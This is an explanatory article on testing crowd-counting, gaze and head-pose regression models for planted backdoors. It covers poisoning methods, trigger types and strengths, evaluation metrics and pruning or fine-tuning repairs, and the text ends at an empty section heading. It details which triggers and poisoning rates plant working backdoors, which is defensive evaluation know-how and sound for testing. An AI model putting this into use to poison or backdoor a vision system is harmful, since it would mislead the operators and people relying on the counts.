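# Testing counting and regression vision models for backdoors before release

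## Counting models, backdoors and the questions a release test must answer

Counting models are computer-vision systems that estimate how many people, vehicles, cells or other objects an image contains. Their uses include crowd management, traffic control and microscopy. Most crowd counters are deep regression models, which are neural networks that output continuous numbers, such as a count, an angle or an image-sized map, instead of a class label. Like other neural networks, they can carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone plants in training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, an overlay, a distortion or a physical object. A backdoored crowd counter might count ordinary scenes correctly but report only a fifth of the people present when an image has a particular overlay of rain streaks. Backdoor testing before release looks for such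 behaviour or measures how easily someone could plant it.

Researchers developed most of the tests for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Counters and angle estimators have no such list, which causes much of the difficulty in testing them.

### How a model turns an image into a count or an angle

A typical crowd counter outputs a density map, an image-sized grid of values whose sum is the estimated number of people. Victor Lempitsky and Andrew Zisserman introduced the idea in 2010. According to *Automatic Cell Counting in Flourescent Microscopy Using Deep Learning* (2021), they fitted a simple linear regression to reproduce small bumps centred on dots that annotators had placed on the objects, then summed the result. Deep networks have replaced the linear regression, but *Object Counting Across Modalities* (Owusu and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes much the same procedure.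 Annotators mark each head with a point, software spreads each point into a small Gaussian blob, and a network learns to predict the resulting map from the image alone.

The sum works because each blob adds up to exactly 1, a condition that *Automatic microscopic cell counting by use of deeply-supervised density regression model* (2019) writes into its definition of the kernel. A toy case makes this concrete. Take an image three cells high and five wide, with two people whose heads sit in the second and fourth cells of the middle row. Give each head 0.6 in its own cell and 0.1 in each of the four cells that touch it. (A real kernel is a smooth curve over many pixels, but the arithmetic is no different.)

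| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Middle row | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Bottom row | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The rows add up to 2.0, which is the count. The centre cell holds 0.2 because both blobs spill into it, so that 0.2 doesn't belong to either person alone. The same rule applies to larger counts. In *Counting Manatee Aggregations using Deep Neural Networks and Anisotropic Gaussian Kernel* (2023), an image of 21 manatees has a training map that sums to 21. A trained network only approximates such a map, so its count for the toy image might be 1.87 or 2.2.

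Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) criticize density maps in *Count Anything* because nothing in the output corresponds one-to-one with an object. This makes testing for backdoors harder. If the toy map's total falls from 2.0 to 0.4, every cell may have shrunk to a fifth of its value, or one person may have vanished and the other faded. The map may show where density went missing, but it contains no list of people to check against the image.

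A detector lists the objects it counts. It proposes boxes, each with a confidence score, discards those below a threshold, removes overlapping duplicates, and counts the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, boxes scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.55 give a count of three. If the last score falls to 0.45, the count drops to two. A detector's count therefore changes by whole numbers, while a density map's total can change by fractions. Detectors are much easier to audit because each box can be checked, but they tend to miss or merge small, tightly packed objects, as Lei and colleagues note, and density maps remain the default for crowds.

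Gaze and head-pose models have far smaller outputs. A gaze model takes a picture of a face and returns two angles, yaw (left or right) and pitch (up or down). A head-pose model also returns roll, the sideways tilt. In *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) used these two tasks to develop what they describe as the first method for identifying backdoored image regression models. The evidence for their method therefore comes from networks that output two or three numbers, whereas a crowd counter can output thousands.

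### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to a small share of the training images, called the poisoning rate, and replace the correct annotations with false ones. *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who can alter some images and the files recording where the heads are, but who does not interfere with the training run. This assumption fits an organisation that trains on its own secure server with data from elsewhere, because securing the server does not protect against data that was poisoned before it arrived.

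Training on the clean and poisoned images together then installs the backdoor. Sun and colleagues write the training objective as the sum of two error terms, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned ones. The terms hardly conflict, because the trigger separates the two groups. A sufficiently flexible network can make both terms small by counting normally when the trigger is absent and producing the attacker's number when it is present.

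This is also why an ordinary accuracy check misses the problem. A clean test set contains no triggers, and a backdoored model has been trained mostly to perform well on images without them. In gaze experiments by Du and colleagues, an unpoisoned model had a mean error of 2.35 degrees on clean images, while four models backdoored by different methods had errors of 1.82, 2.32, 2.33 and 2.61 degrees. Three of the four backdoored models would therefore have ranked ahead of the unpoisoned one on clean accuracy. On triggered images, the backdoored models' predictions were on average between 0.72 and 3.25 degrees from the direction the attacker had chosen. Classifiers show the same pattern. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to BadNets, an early attack that stamped a visible patch on a few training images, relabelled them,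 and left accuracy on normal images essentially unchanged.

Poisoning the training data is only one way to plant a backdoor. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SecureGaze* that gaze datasets are scarce and hard to collect, which pushes developers towards unverified public data, outsourced training and pre-trained models. Each of these gives an outsider some control over the model. An attacker who can edit a finished model file doesn't need to poison any data, so searching the training data would not reveal the backdoor.

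Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a normally trained model gets it badly wrong. The attacker changes only the input and exploits a weakness the model already had. A backdoor requires earlier interference with the data, the training or the weights. Abbasi and colleagues report that some attacks need both a poisoned model and a specially computed input, so the boundary isn't perfectly clean. The distinction still matters for testing, because an evaluator who searches hard enough for a small image change that ruins a count will probably find one even in an unpoisoned model. Finding such a change is a reason to look closer. To call it a backdoor, the evaluator needs to show that a comparable unpoisoned model does not respond in the same way.

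### Whether a backdoor exists, and how easily one could

"Is this model safe from backdoors?" runs together two questions that need different experiments.

One question a release test must answer is whether this particular model file contains a backdoor. The evaluator tests the exact weights that the developer plans to release, and the finding applies only to those weights. If the developer later retrains the model on new data, the new weights need their own test.

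The other question is susceptibility, or how easily this architecture could acquire a backdoor when trained through this data pipeline. To measure it, the evaluator trains fresh copies, plants known backdoors in them at several poisoning rates, and records the lowest rate that works. Susceptibility can be high even when the release candidate is clean. A model from a pipeline that resists poisoned data well may still contain a backdoor if someone altered its weights after training. Finding a backdoor in the release candidate is a reason to withhold it, while high susceptibility is a reason to control who can contribute images and annotations.

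The copies, which have known planted backdoors, also serve as positive controls to check that a detection test can find a backdoor when one is there. Without such a control, a clean result is hard to interpret, because the test may not work on that kind of model.

Theory gives limited guidance on susceptibility to backdoors. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) analyses backdoors in linear regression because, it argues, firm mathematical foundations are lacking even for basic models. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can backdoor a linear regressor with high probability, provided the attacker knows the architecture, the learning algorithm and the size and scale of the training set. The poisoned example must also be large enough in magnitude, and the required magnitude grows with the number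 of clean examples. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the result doesn't carry straight over to an image counter. It still weakens the argument that an attacker who can reach only a handful of examples must be harmless.

### What the evaluator has to work with

Which tests are possible depends on what the developer hands over.

| The evaluator has | What this allows |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Run altered images through the model and measure how far the numbers move; doing this with many candidate triggers at several strengths is a trigger sweep |
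| Model weights | Examine internal activations, and search by optimisation for a small input change that produces backdoor-like behaviour (trigger reconstruction) |
| Clean images with correct annotations | Measure ordinary error, and supply the base images for every other test |
| Training data | Look for suspicious images and false annotations, and retrain the model from scratch |
| Reference models | Compare responses with those of models trained on trusted data |

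The kinds of access a tester may have can't be ranked simply from least to most. An outside auditor may have the model's weights but no training data, while a customer of an online counting service may have thousands of good images but see only the model's outputs. In their 2024 work on regression models, Du and colleagues assume access to the full trained model and a small set of clean, correctly annotated images. Someone who has bought or downloaded a model and kept some data of their own has roughly this access.

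Reference models are the easiest part of the test to leave out, but for counters they may be the most important. Rain streaks hide heads and add texture, so overlaying rain also changes an unpoisoned model's count. On one set of street scenes, the five unpoisoned counters that Sun and colleagues tested gave, on average, between 0.78 and 1.25 times the true count under the rain overlay used as the trigger. Without a reference model, a tester who saw a count rise by a fifth under rain could easily mistake ordinary sensitivity to rain for a backdoor.

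### Measuring the error and the attack

The standard measure of a counter is mean absolute error, or MAE. For N images with true counts c and estimated counts ĉ,

MAE = (1/N) Σ |ĉ − c|.

Mean absolute error is in units of people, and lower is better. Root mean squared error, which is often reported with it, squares the differences before averaging and so gives large misses more weight. Both use only total counts. Owusu and Sheshappanavar illustrate this weakness with a scene of ten apples and three tomatoes. A model that finds seven apples and mistakes all three tomatoes for apples outputs ten, so its error is zero.

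The count ratio is the estimated count divided by the true count, averaged over images. It suits backdoor work because attackers of counters often aim at a multiple of the true count. The target ratio is the multiple they want, so 0.2 means a fifth of the people present. The count ratio has a blind spot of its own: one image at half the true count and another at one and a half times average out to a perfect 1. MAE would catch that, so it makes sense to report the two together. (The formula that Sun and colleagues print for triggered images also divides by the target ratio, which would give a perfect attack a score of 1. Their tabulated values, such as 0.22 for a target of 0.2, only make sense as the plain ratio of estimated to true count.)

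Attack error is the mean distance between the model's outputs on triggered inputs and the output the attacker wanted. A low attack error means the attack works, so unlike other errors in model testing, a low value is bad.

For example, an attacker with a target ratio of 0.2 wants the model to count 20 people in a triggered image that shows 100. On four such images, the model returns 19, 22, 24 and 31. Its MAE against the true counts is 76 people, and the count ratio is 0.24. The attack error is the average of 1, 2, 4 and 11, or 4.5 people, so by any reasonable reading the backdoor works.

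Attack success rate, the standard measure for classifiers, would not detect it at all. This rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model returns exactly the attacker's label. Exact matching works for labels such as "stop sign", but none of the four counts above equals 20, so the success rate is zero. The evaluator can instead accept counts within a set tolerance of the target. The rate is then 50 per cent with a tolerance of two people and 75 per cent with a tolerance of five. Because the rate depends so heavily on the tolerance, the evaluator has to fix the tolerance before looking at the results and state it beside the rate. Du and colleagues avoid the problem for angles by reporting attack error, which they call the counterpart of attack success rate.

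Attack error still needs a baseline. If an attacker wants a gaze model to output "straight ahead" and most people in the test images are already looking nearly straight ahead, an unpoisoned model will also have a low attack error. Running the same triggered images through a reference model shows how close the outputs would be to the attacker's target without a backdoor. For counting models, the size of the target also matters, because an error of 4.5 people is noticeable when the target is 20 but trivial when it is 2,000.

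### Fixed and proportional targets

An attacker of a regression model can choose a fixed target, where every triggered image gives the same output regardless of what it shows, or a proportional target, where the trigger multiplies each image's count by the same factor.

In scenes with 50, 200 and 1,000 people, a backdoor with a fixed target of 40 produces a count of 40 every time, while one with a proportional target of 0.2 produces 10, 40 and 200. Both give 40 for the middle scene, so an evaluator cannot tell from a single triggered image which kind of backdoor is present. Not every metric suits both kinds. Under the fixed target, the ratios of predicted to true count are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.04, and their average, about 0.35, describes none of the three scenes.

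The difference between fixed and proportional targets matters most for detection. A fixed target is conspicuous because outputs that should vary collapse to one value, so a search for an input change that makes all the outputs agree can find it. Under a proportional target, the outputs still vary and the busiest scene still gets the highest count. If the outputs track the true counts, a ratio of 0.2 cuts their variance to 4 per cent of its clean level, and a ratio of 2 raises it to four times that level.

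The literature sometimes blurs the distinction between fixed targets and targets that scale with the true count. Du and colleagues cite the crowd-counting attack as an example of a backdoor that forces a fixed output vector, but Sun and colleagues defined their target as a ratio to the true count. A detector's high score on gaze models with fixed targets is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a backdoor that makes a crowd counter report a fifth of the true count.

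## Planted backdoors in crowd-counting models

Sun and colleagues planted backdoors with proportional targets in five crowd-counting models, in what they describe as the first study of backdoors for this task. They chose the triggers and targets themselves, so their experiments measure how susceptible the models are to backdoors and don't test whether an evaluator could find one with an unknown trigger.

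### Five counters, four datasets and a rain overlay

The five counters (CSRNet, Bayesian Crowd Counting, CAN, SFANet and KDMG) are all convolutional networks, which compute their output from small, overlapping neighbourhoods of pixels. The researchers trained all five on ShanghaiTech B, which has 716 street photographs with an average of about 124 people each. They also trained CSRNet on three other datasets. ShanghaiTech A has 482 images with about 500 people each, Venice has 167 frames from four video sequences, and TRANCOS has traffic images with about 38 vehicles each.

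They poisoned between 5 and 20 per cent of the training images. To each poisoned image they added a faint overlay of rain, snow or light across the whole frame, weak enough to leave the people visible. To make the model undercount, they deleted some of the head annotations for those images. To make it overcount, they added annotations near the existing ones or, for targets of 2 and 3, scaled up the density map. The main results all use the rain overlay.

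The study also has two control conditions. In one, unpoisoned models counted the people in images with the rain overlay. In the other, called "overlay only" here, a tenth of the training images had the overlay but kept their correct annotations.

### Results on ShanghaiTech B

The table gives the count ratio of each model on test images with rain. Every poisoned model had the overlay on 10 per cent of its training images.

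| Counter | Unpoisoned | Overlay only | Target 0.2 | Target 1.2 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 1.25 | 1.05 | 0.24 | 1.13 | 1.77 | 2.54 |
| Bayesian Crowd Counting | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 2.56 |
| CAN | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.18 | 1.92 | 3.05 |
| SFANet | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 1.14 | 1.82 | 3.03 |
| KDMG | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 1.78 | 2.48 |

With a target ratio of 0.2, CSRNet's count ratio was 0.98 on clean images and 0.24 on triggered ones. In a street scene with 124 people, it would count about 122 without the trigger and 30 with it. Four of the five counters came reasonably close to the target. The exception, SFANet, still undercounted by 40% on triggered images.

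The attack also worked with less poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the triggered ratios for a target of 0.2 ran from 0.23 to 0.44, so every counter missed more than half the crowd on average. ShanghaiTech B has 400 training images, so 20 altered images were enough. Sun and colleagues conclude that 15 per cent is sufficient for an effective attack, but they judge effectiveness by closeness to the target. For a release decision, a counter that misses two-thirds of a crowd is a failure, and CSRNet reached that point at 5 per cent. They tested no lower rate, so the experiments don't show the minimum needed for the attack to work.

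Raising the poisoning rate further brought small and irregular gains. CSRNet went from 0.33 at 5 per cent to 0.24, 0.22 and 0.22 at the higher rates. SFANet went from 0.44 to 0.59, then to 0.41 and 0.34, so its backdoor was weaker at 10 per cent than at 5. Chance differences between training runs may explain the reversal, since the results table has one number per setting and no measure of spread. The paper also suggests such differences by giving two triggered ratios for CSRNet on ShanghaiTech A with a target of 0.2 and 10 per cent poisoning, 0.29 in its main results and 0.21 in a later experiment. Gaps of less than about 0.1 between two models therefore deserve little weight.

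Extreme targets were harder to hit. CSRNet reached 1.77 times the true count for a target of 2 and 2.54 times for a target of 3. On ShanghaiTech A, a target of 0.05 produced 0.14. Most of the misses were towards the true count, which fits Sun and colleagues' explanation that the network is also learning ordinary density maps, which pull its triggered output back towards normal. Even so, the attacker clearly influences a counter that reports two and a half times the real crowd.

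The paper's claim that ShanghaiTech A is notably harder to attack than the other datasets looks weaker, as does its suggestion that dense, varied scenes give some natural resistance. Developers shouldn't count on crowded training scenes for protection. For CSRNet with a target of 0.2 and 10 per cent poisoning, the triggered ratio was 0.29 on ShanghaiTech A, 0.24 on ShanghaiTech B, 0.25 on Venice and 0.39 on TRANCOS. The attack was least accurate on TRANCOS, whose traffic images are the sparsest of the four. With a target of 3, the attack came closer to it on ShanghaiTech A than on ShanghaiTech B or Venice.

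### How to read the published ratios

In the overlay-only condition, CSRNet's triggered ratio was 1.05, so adding rain to the training images without changing their annotations did not plant a backdoor. Training on the false counts causes the model to undercount when rain is present.

The paper treats the 1.05 result as a failed attack, which confirms that the table gives plain count ratios and that the extra division by the target in the printed formula is a mistake. With that division, 1.05 would mean a plain ratio of 0.21, a nearly perfect attack.

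The description of the altered annotations has a similar error. It defines the target ratio as the share of heads to remove, so a target of 0.2 would leave 80 per cent of the people. The results fit only the opposite reading, in which 20 per cent of the heads remain. Anyone who rebuilds these models as positive controls should add up the altered counts before training. Otherwise, they may plant a much weaker backdoor than they intended and blame the detection test for missing it.

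### Ordinary sensitivity to rain

Weather can cause errors that look like the effect of a backdoor. The unpoisoned CSRNet model overcounted by 25 per cent in the rain, while the one with a planted target of 1.2 overcounted by 13 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at these two numbers would suspect the unpoisoned model.

The unpoisoned versions of the other four architectures undercounted in the rain, with ratios of 0.78 to 0.97, while the backdoored versions with a target of 1.2 overcounted, with ratios of 1.10 to 1.18. An evaluator who compared the backdoored KDMG model with an unpoisoned one would see the ratio rise from 0.84 to 1.17 and have good reason to investigate. But if the evaluator treated the full range across unpoisoned models, 0.78 to 1.25, as normal, all five backdoored models would fall inside it.

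The training data matters as much as the architecture. Under the same overlay, unpoisoned CSRNet gave ratios of 0.80 on ShanghaiTech A, 1.25 on ShanghaiTech B, 0.77 on Venice and 1.03 on TRANCOS. A reference model trained on a different dataset could therefore differ from the normal response even in direction.

The overlay-only models seem to be a better comparison. Training on some rainy images with correct annotations brought the five ratios to between 0.94 and 1.05, because the counters had learned to count in that kind of rain. The models with a target of 1.2 differed from this baseline by 0.08 to 0.19. The smallest difference, for CSRNet, is no larger than the gap between the paper's two figures for a single setting on ShanghaiTech A, so distinguishing it from chance would take several reference models. The reference models also need to have been trained on roughly the same weather as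 the candidate. If the developer never trained the release candidate on rainy images, a candidate without a backdoor might score 1.25 while the rain-trained reference scored 1.05.

Large reductions are much easier to recognise. None of the unpoisoned models fell below 0.77 in the rain, while the models with a target of 0.2 scored between 0.16 and 0.59 on ShanghaiTech B. An attacker who only wants to hide a fifth of a crowd, perhaps to keep a venue's count under its legal capacity, would be much harder to catch with this measure.

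Other researchers have found the same sensitivity in ordinary counters. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Crowds in Bad Weather*, report that existing methods perform poorly in haze, rain and snow. Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*, ran a much broader test of 26 unpoisoned counters on images with 23 kinds of corruption at three strengths. Averaged over models, strengths and four datasets, cast shadows raised the counting error by 11.5 per cent and haze by 84 per cent. Blurring the distant part of the scene nearly doubled it. These figures don't show whether the models counted too many people or too few, so they can't replace count ratios from a reference model. They show that image changes unrelated to any backdoor can cause very large errors.

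Hasan and Peng also found that accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted ones. Two counters with the same clean error can respond differently to rain, so matching a reference model to the candidate on clean error isn't enough. Developers often compress a counter for small devices by storing its numbers as 8-bit integers, and this also changed the models' responses to corruption, in no consistent direction. If the developer plans to release the compressed version, the evaluator should test that version and compress the reference models the same way.

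### Why small patches failed

Classifier backdoors often use a small patch as the trigger. Sun and colleagues tried patches of 5 by 5 pixels on CSRNet, poisoning 20 per cent of the training images, but the predicted density maps looked much the same as without a trigger. They then varied the size of a snow overlay on ShanghaiTech A, from 200 by 200 pixels up to the whole image, and larger overlays brought the count closer to the target of 0.2. Rain and snow overlays worked better than light, which they attribute to the many scattered specks that interfere with the heads in the image.

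This is largely because density maps are local. A classifier produces one label for the whole image, so a patch only has to change one decision. In a convolutional counter, each cell of the density map depends on a limited area of the image, called its receptive field. A patch can change only the cells whose receptive fields include it, and the other cells still add their normal share to the count.

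Suppose an attacker wants a model to report a fifth of the true count when an image contains a trigger patch of 200 by 200 pixels. In an image of 1,000 by 800 pixels, with people spread evenly across it, the patch covers 5 per cent of the area. If its influence extends another 100 pixels on every side, it can alter the density over an area of 400 by 400 pixels, or 20 per cent of the image. Even if the model cuts the density there to a fifth, the total is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 of the true count. An overlay that covers the whole image puts part of the trigger inside every receptive field, so the model can cut the density everywhere by the same factor.

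Training runs into the same obstacle. A cell far from the patch receives identical pixels in the clean and poisoned versions of a scene, but the annotations demand full density in one and a fifth of it in the other. If the network can't tell the cases apart, the output that minimises squared error is the average of the two demands. With 20 per cent of the images poisoned and a target of 0.2, that average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2, which again happens to be 0.84. The network would then undercount slightly everywhere, with or without the patch. (A real network can also memorise individual training images, so this is only an idealised calculation.)

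### Models that use the whole image

The argument from locality weakens as receptive fields grow. *RCCFormer* (2025) states that limited receptive fields constrain the accuracy of convolutional counters, and proposes a transformer, a network whose attention layers can combine information from distant parts of an image. In such a model, a patch in one corner could in principle affect the predicted density in the opposite corner.

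Some transformer counters produce no density map. *TCFormer* (2025) condenses the image into one set of features and computes the count directly from it. Two of the 26 models that Hasan and Peng test are also transformers that output only a count. The output of these models is more like a gaze model's than CSRNet's, and its form does not confine a patch's effect to the area around the patch.

Research on other models with image-sized outputs shows that a small trigger can control the entire output. Depth estimation, in which a network predicts the distance to every pixel in a photograph, is the closest comparison because its output is also a map of continuous numbers. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BadDepth*, trained depth models on images that paired a white patch with one fixed depth map. The models returned that map for any image containing the patch, regardless of the scene.

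Their main experiments aimed only to make a single vehicle disappear from the depth map. With a patch of 40 by 40 pixels on the vehicle and 10 per cent of the training images poisoned, only 17 to 33 per cent of the pixels in the target region still had roughly the right depth. On clean images, the same four models got more than 95 per cent of pixels roughly right. This result is compatible with locality, since the patch sat on the object it altered. The fixed depth map is the stronger counterexample, though a fixed output is probably easier to learn than a proportional one, which still requires the network to estimate the real crowd size before scaling it down.

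Segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, can also be backdoored. *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) causes a model to misclassify chosen pixels by placing a trigger outside them, either nearby or far away. The attack exploits how these networks combine context from across the image. It shows that a local change to the input can have distant effects even when the output is image-sized. Because segmentation is classification rather than regression, the attack is only weak evidence of how precisely a distant patch could control a count.

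No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a transformer counter. The finding that small patches fail as triggers comes from one older convolutional design, so an evaluator of a transformer counter should plant both patches and overlays in the positive controls.

### A partial replication

Luo (2025), in *Vulnerability and Defense*, repeated part of the work on ShanghaiTech B with two counters, CSRNet and CLIP-EBC. CLIP-EBC sorts the number of people in each block of the image into intervals and so treats counting partly as classification. Luo used a version with a convolutional image encoder, so this experiment doesn't answer the question about transformers either. The trigger was a faint cartoon over the whole image, which suggests that large overlays needn't look like weather to work.

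Luo added 40 poisoned images to the 400 clean ones. In separate experiments, the altered annotations removed 100 people, added 100, halved the crowd or multiplied it. Removing 100 people succeeded on 96 per cent of triggered images for both counters, CSRNet and CLIP-EBC. Adding 100 succeeded on only 21 per cent for CSRNet and 37 per cent for CLIP-EBC.

Those rates are hard to interpret because Luo's standard for success is loose. An attack meant to lower the count succeeded if the model reported less than 0.9 times the true count, and one meant to raise it succeeded if the model reported more than 1.1 times the true count. The unpoisoned CSRNet fell outside that range on 32 per cent of clean images. Luo gives no figures for unpoisoned models on images with the overlay, so it is unclear how many of the successes are ordinary errors, and the 21 per cent success rate for adding people may include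 no backdoor effect.

When the attack halved the annotations, 94 per cent of CSRNet's triggered counts met the standard for success, but more than half of those were still between 0.7 and 0.9 times the true count. In CLIP-EBC, hardly any counts fell below 0.7 times the true count. Removing 100 people had a stronger effect, with 35 per cent of CSRNet's triggered counts falling below half the true count. Luo's results therefore support the basic finding that a full-image overlay can plant a backdoor in a counter, but the attacker's control over the count is much less consistent.

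The backdoor may not be well hidden, because the share of clean images that CSRNet counted to within 10 per cent fell from 68 per cent without a backdoor to between 41 and 50 per cent with one. This is a serious loss of accuracy, though Luo describes it as a small decrease. An average count ratio near 1 could conceal such a loss.

### Pruning and fine-tuning as repairs

If an evaluator finds a backdoor, the developer may want to remove it without starting again. Pruning, a standard repair for classifiers, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the theory that some of them respond only to the trigger. Fine-pruning adds further training afterwards to restore accuracy. Sun and colleagues tried both on a backdoored CSRNet, using ShanghaiTech A, a target of 0.2 and 10 per cent poisoning. They deleted up to 90 per cent of the neurons in selected layers.

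Pruning brought the triggered ratio back up to 0.95, but it also made the model much less accurate on clean images. The clean ratio rose from about 1 to 1.83, and the mean absolute error on clean images rose from 92.41 to 415.55 people. The test images in ShanghaiTech A contain 433 people on average, according to Hasan and Peng, so a program that always answered "zero" would have an error of 433, only slightly worse than the pruned model's.

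It's also doubtful that pruning removed the backdoor. The pruned model reported 1.83 times the true count without the rain trigger and 0.95 times with it, so rain still cut its estimate roughly in half. The triggered ratio was close to 1 only because the drop caused by the trigger happened to offset the pruned model's large overcount. Tests of a repair should compare triggered and clean outputs from the same repaired model, because the triggered ratio alone can mislead.

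(The starting error of 92.41 is itself high. Hasan and Peng measured 67.4 for an unpoisoned CSRNet on the same dataset. The two teams trained their models separately, so the backdoor may or may not account for the difference.)

A more selective method, adversarial neuron pruning, did no better. It looks for neurons where small disturbances cause large errors, then uses a small set of clean images to learn which ones to switch off. Sun and colleagues adapted it to counting by replacing the classification error with the error in the density map. The triggered ratio rose only from 0.21 to 0.25, and clean accuracy again fell sharply. They infer that the neurons responsible for the backdoor also do ordinary counting. This is plausible for a proportional target, since the model still has to estimate the size of the crowd to report a fifth of it.

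Fine-tuning on clean data worked better in Luo's experiments. It cut the success rate of the attack that removed 100 people from 96 to 20 per cent in CLIP-EBC. In CSRNet the rate fell only to 74 per cent, but nearly all the remaining successes were mild undercounts of 10 to 30 per cent, and no triggered count was below half the true count. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their depth models for five rounds, but the backdoor did not weaken, and pruning 10 per cent of each model didn't weaken it either.

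The amount of training may explain part of that difference. Luo used 440 clean images, including the entire original training set, and trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data), as many as CSRNet had originally needed. A developer with that much trusted data and computing time could train a new counter instead, provided any pre-trained layers it starts from also come from a trusted source.

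## Trigger sweeps on gaze and head-pose models

An evaluator with an unfamiliar model has to guess the trigger, unlike the researchers in the crowd-counting experiments. The simplest way is a trigger sweep. No published study appears to include a sweep of a regression model whose trigger was unknown beforehand. The closest evidence comes from students at Delft University of Technology, who planted many kinds of trigger in gaze and head-pose models in 2024 and 2025.

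Their reports are bachelor theses without peer review, and the samples are small. For most settings the student trained one model, so a difference between two settings may be luck. The gaze dataset, MPIIFaceGaze, has 45,000 pictures of only 15 people, and the head-pose dataset, Pandora, covers about 20. The same two supervisors, Guohao Lan and Lingyu Du, oversaw all the projects, so they aren't independent replications either. (Du is also the lead author of the 2024 defence for regression models.)

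### The planted triggers

Each network in the table below is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, with its last layer replaced to output two or three angles. The students gave every backdoor a fixed target.

Two students tested small local triggers. Coster (2025), in *Backdoor attacks on deep regresion models*, used a 4-by-4-pixel checkerboard, placed in a corner or at a random position, and a single green pixel in a corner. Bentsnijder (2024), in *Invisible Threats*, tried a yellow square, but also noise, blur, a stretched border and a faint pattern over the whole picture.

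Others changed the brightness of the whole image. Vidican (2024), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Models*, and Gulyás (2025), in *Manipulating Head Pose Estimation Models*, each used a ramp, which brightens gradually from one edge to the other, and a sinusoidal pattern, which adds faint, regular stripes. Surdykowski (2025), in *Full Image Backdoor Attacks on Gaze Estimation Networks*, compared stripes with a smooth random pattern built from low frequencies, which looks like slightly uneven lighting. Pattern strengths are given in brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

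A warping trigger stretches the image slightly, moving pixels instead of brightening them. van de Meene (2024), in *The susceptibility of deep regression models to imperceptible backdoor attacks*, applied warping to gaze models, and Styslavski (2024), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Regression Using the WaNet Method*, applied it to head-pose models.

| Study | Task | Triggers and strengths | Poisoning rate | Clean error | Attack error |
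|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coster | Head pose | Checkerboard, single pixel | 0.1–50% | 1.60–2.46° | 0.26–87.0° |
| Bentsnijder | Gaze | Square, noise, blur, border, pattern | 5% | 1.06–2.42° | 0.11–101.7° |
| Vidican | Gaze | Ramp 15, triangular ramp 40, stripes 5 | About 5% | 1.74–2.04° | 0.44–9.97° |
| Surdykowski | Gaze | Stripes 1–50, smooth random pattern 5–50 | 10% (stripes) | 3.77–5.55° | 0.05–8.87° |
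| Gulyás | Head pose | Ramp 20–70, stripes 5–30 | 5–50% | 5.65–6.39° | See below |
| van de Meene | Gaze | Warp, main setting 1.0 | Not stated | 2.27° | 0.78° |
| Styslavski | Head pose | Warp 0.25–1.75 | 10% | 1.61–2.12° | 1.61–58.3° |

The errors aren't comparable from row to row. Coster and Gulyás average the errors of the three head angles, so a 30-degree mistake in yaw alone counts as 10 degrees, while most of the others measure the angle between two directions. The errors also depend on how each student divided the data. Gulyás's unpoisoned model had an error of 2.74 degrees on a random fifth of the images, while the backdoored models had errors around 6 degrees on whole folders of images held back from training. That harder test probably explains more of the gap than the backdoors do. A reference model is only useful if it is tested the same way as the candidate.

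The table omits Gulyás's attack errors because the published figures seem to mix clean and triggered images. In the ramp model with 10 per cent poisoning, the error was 6.03 degrees on the clean set and 5.42 degrees on the "poisoned" set, almost exactly nine-tenths of the clean error. The other models trained with false labels on images of every pose show the same pattern. Apparently only the poisoned share of each test set carried the trigger, and the error on those images was close to zero.

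### Which triggers the networks learned

Regular stripes were the easiest trigger to plant. Surdykowski's networks learned them at every frequency and strength tried, and even a change of one brightness level gave an attack error of only 0.84 degrees. The smooth random pattern had to be much stronger. Its attack error was 8.87 degrees at strength 5 and didn't settle below 2 degrees until strength 25. Similarly, Vidican found an error of 0.44 degrees for stripes of strength 5 and 9.97 degrees for a ramp of strength 15. The network can probably distinguish stripes so easily because ordinary photographs contain plenty of gradual lighting changes but few perfectly even stripes.

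Small differences in a trigger's size or strength sometimes determined whether the attack worked. In Bentsnijder's experiments, a yellow square covering 1 per cent of the image gave an attack error of 98 degrees, about the same as an unpoisoned model, while one covering 2 per cent gave 0.70 degrees. But a border stretched by 5 pixels worked fairly well (6.05 degrees), and one stretched by 10 failed completely. Each setting was tested with only one model, so the failure at 10 pixels may just be due to an unlucky training run.

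Coster's results show how little poisoned data a visible trigger can need. With 0.1 per cent of the training images poisoned, about 106 pictures, the single green pixel produced an attack error of 5.1 degrees. The target was a yaw of 90 degrees, so a network that ignored the trigger would have scored above 30. The checkerboard at random positions was harder to learn. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, its error was 18.1 degrees, compared with 2.0 for the same checkerboard in a fixed corner. (Its error of 87.0 degrees at 0.3 per cent is far higher than an ignored trigger should give, and Coster doesn't explain it.)

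### Deciding when an angle counts as a hit

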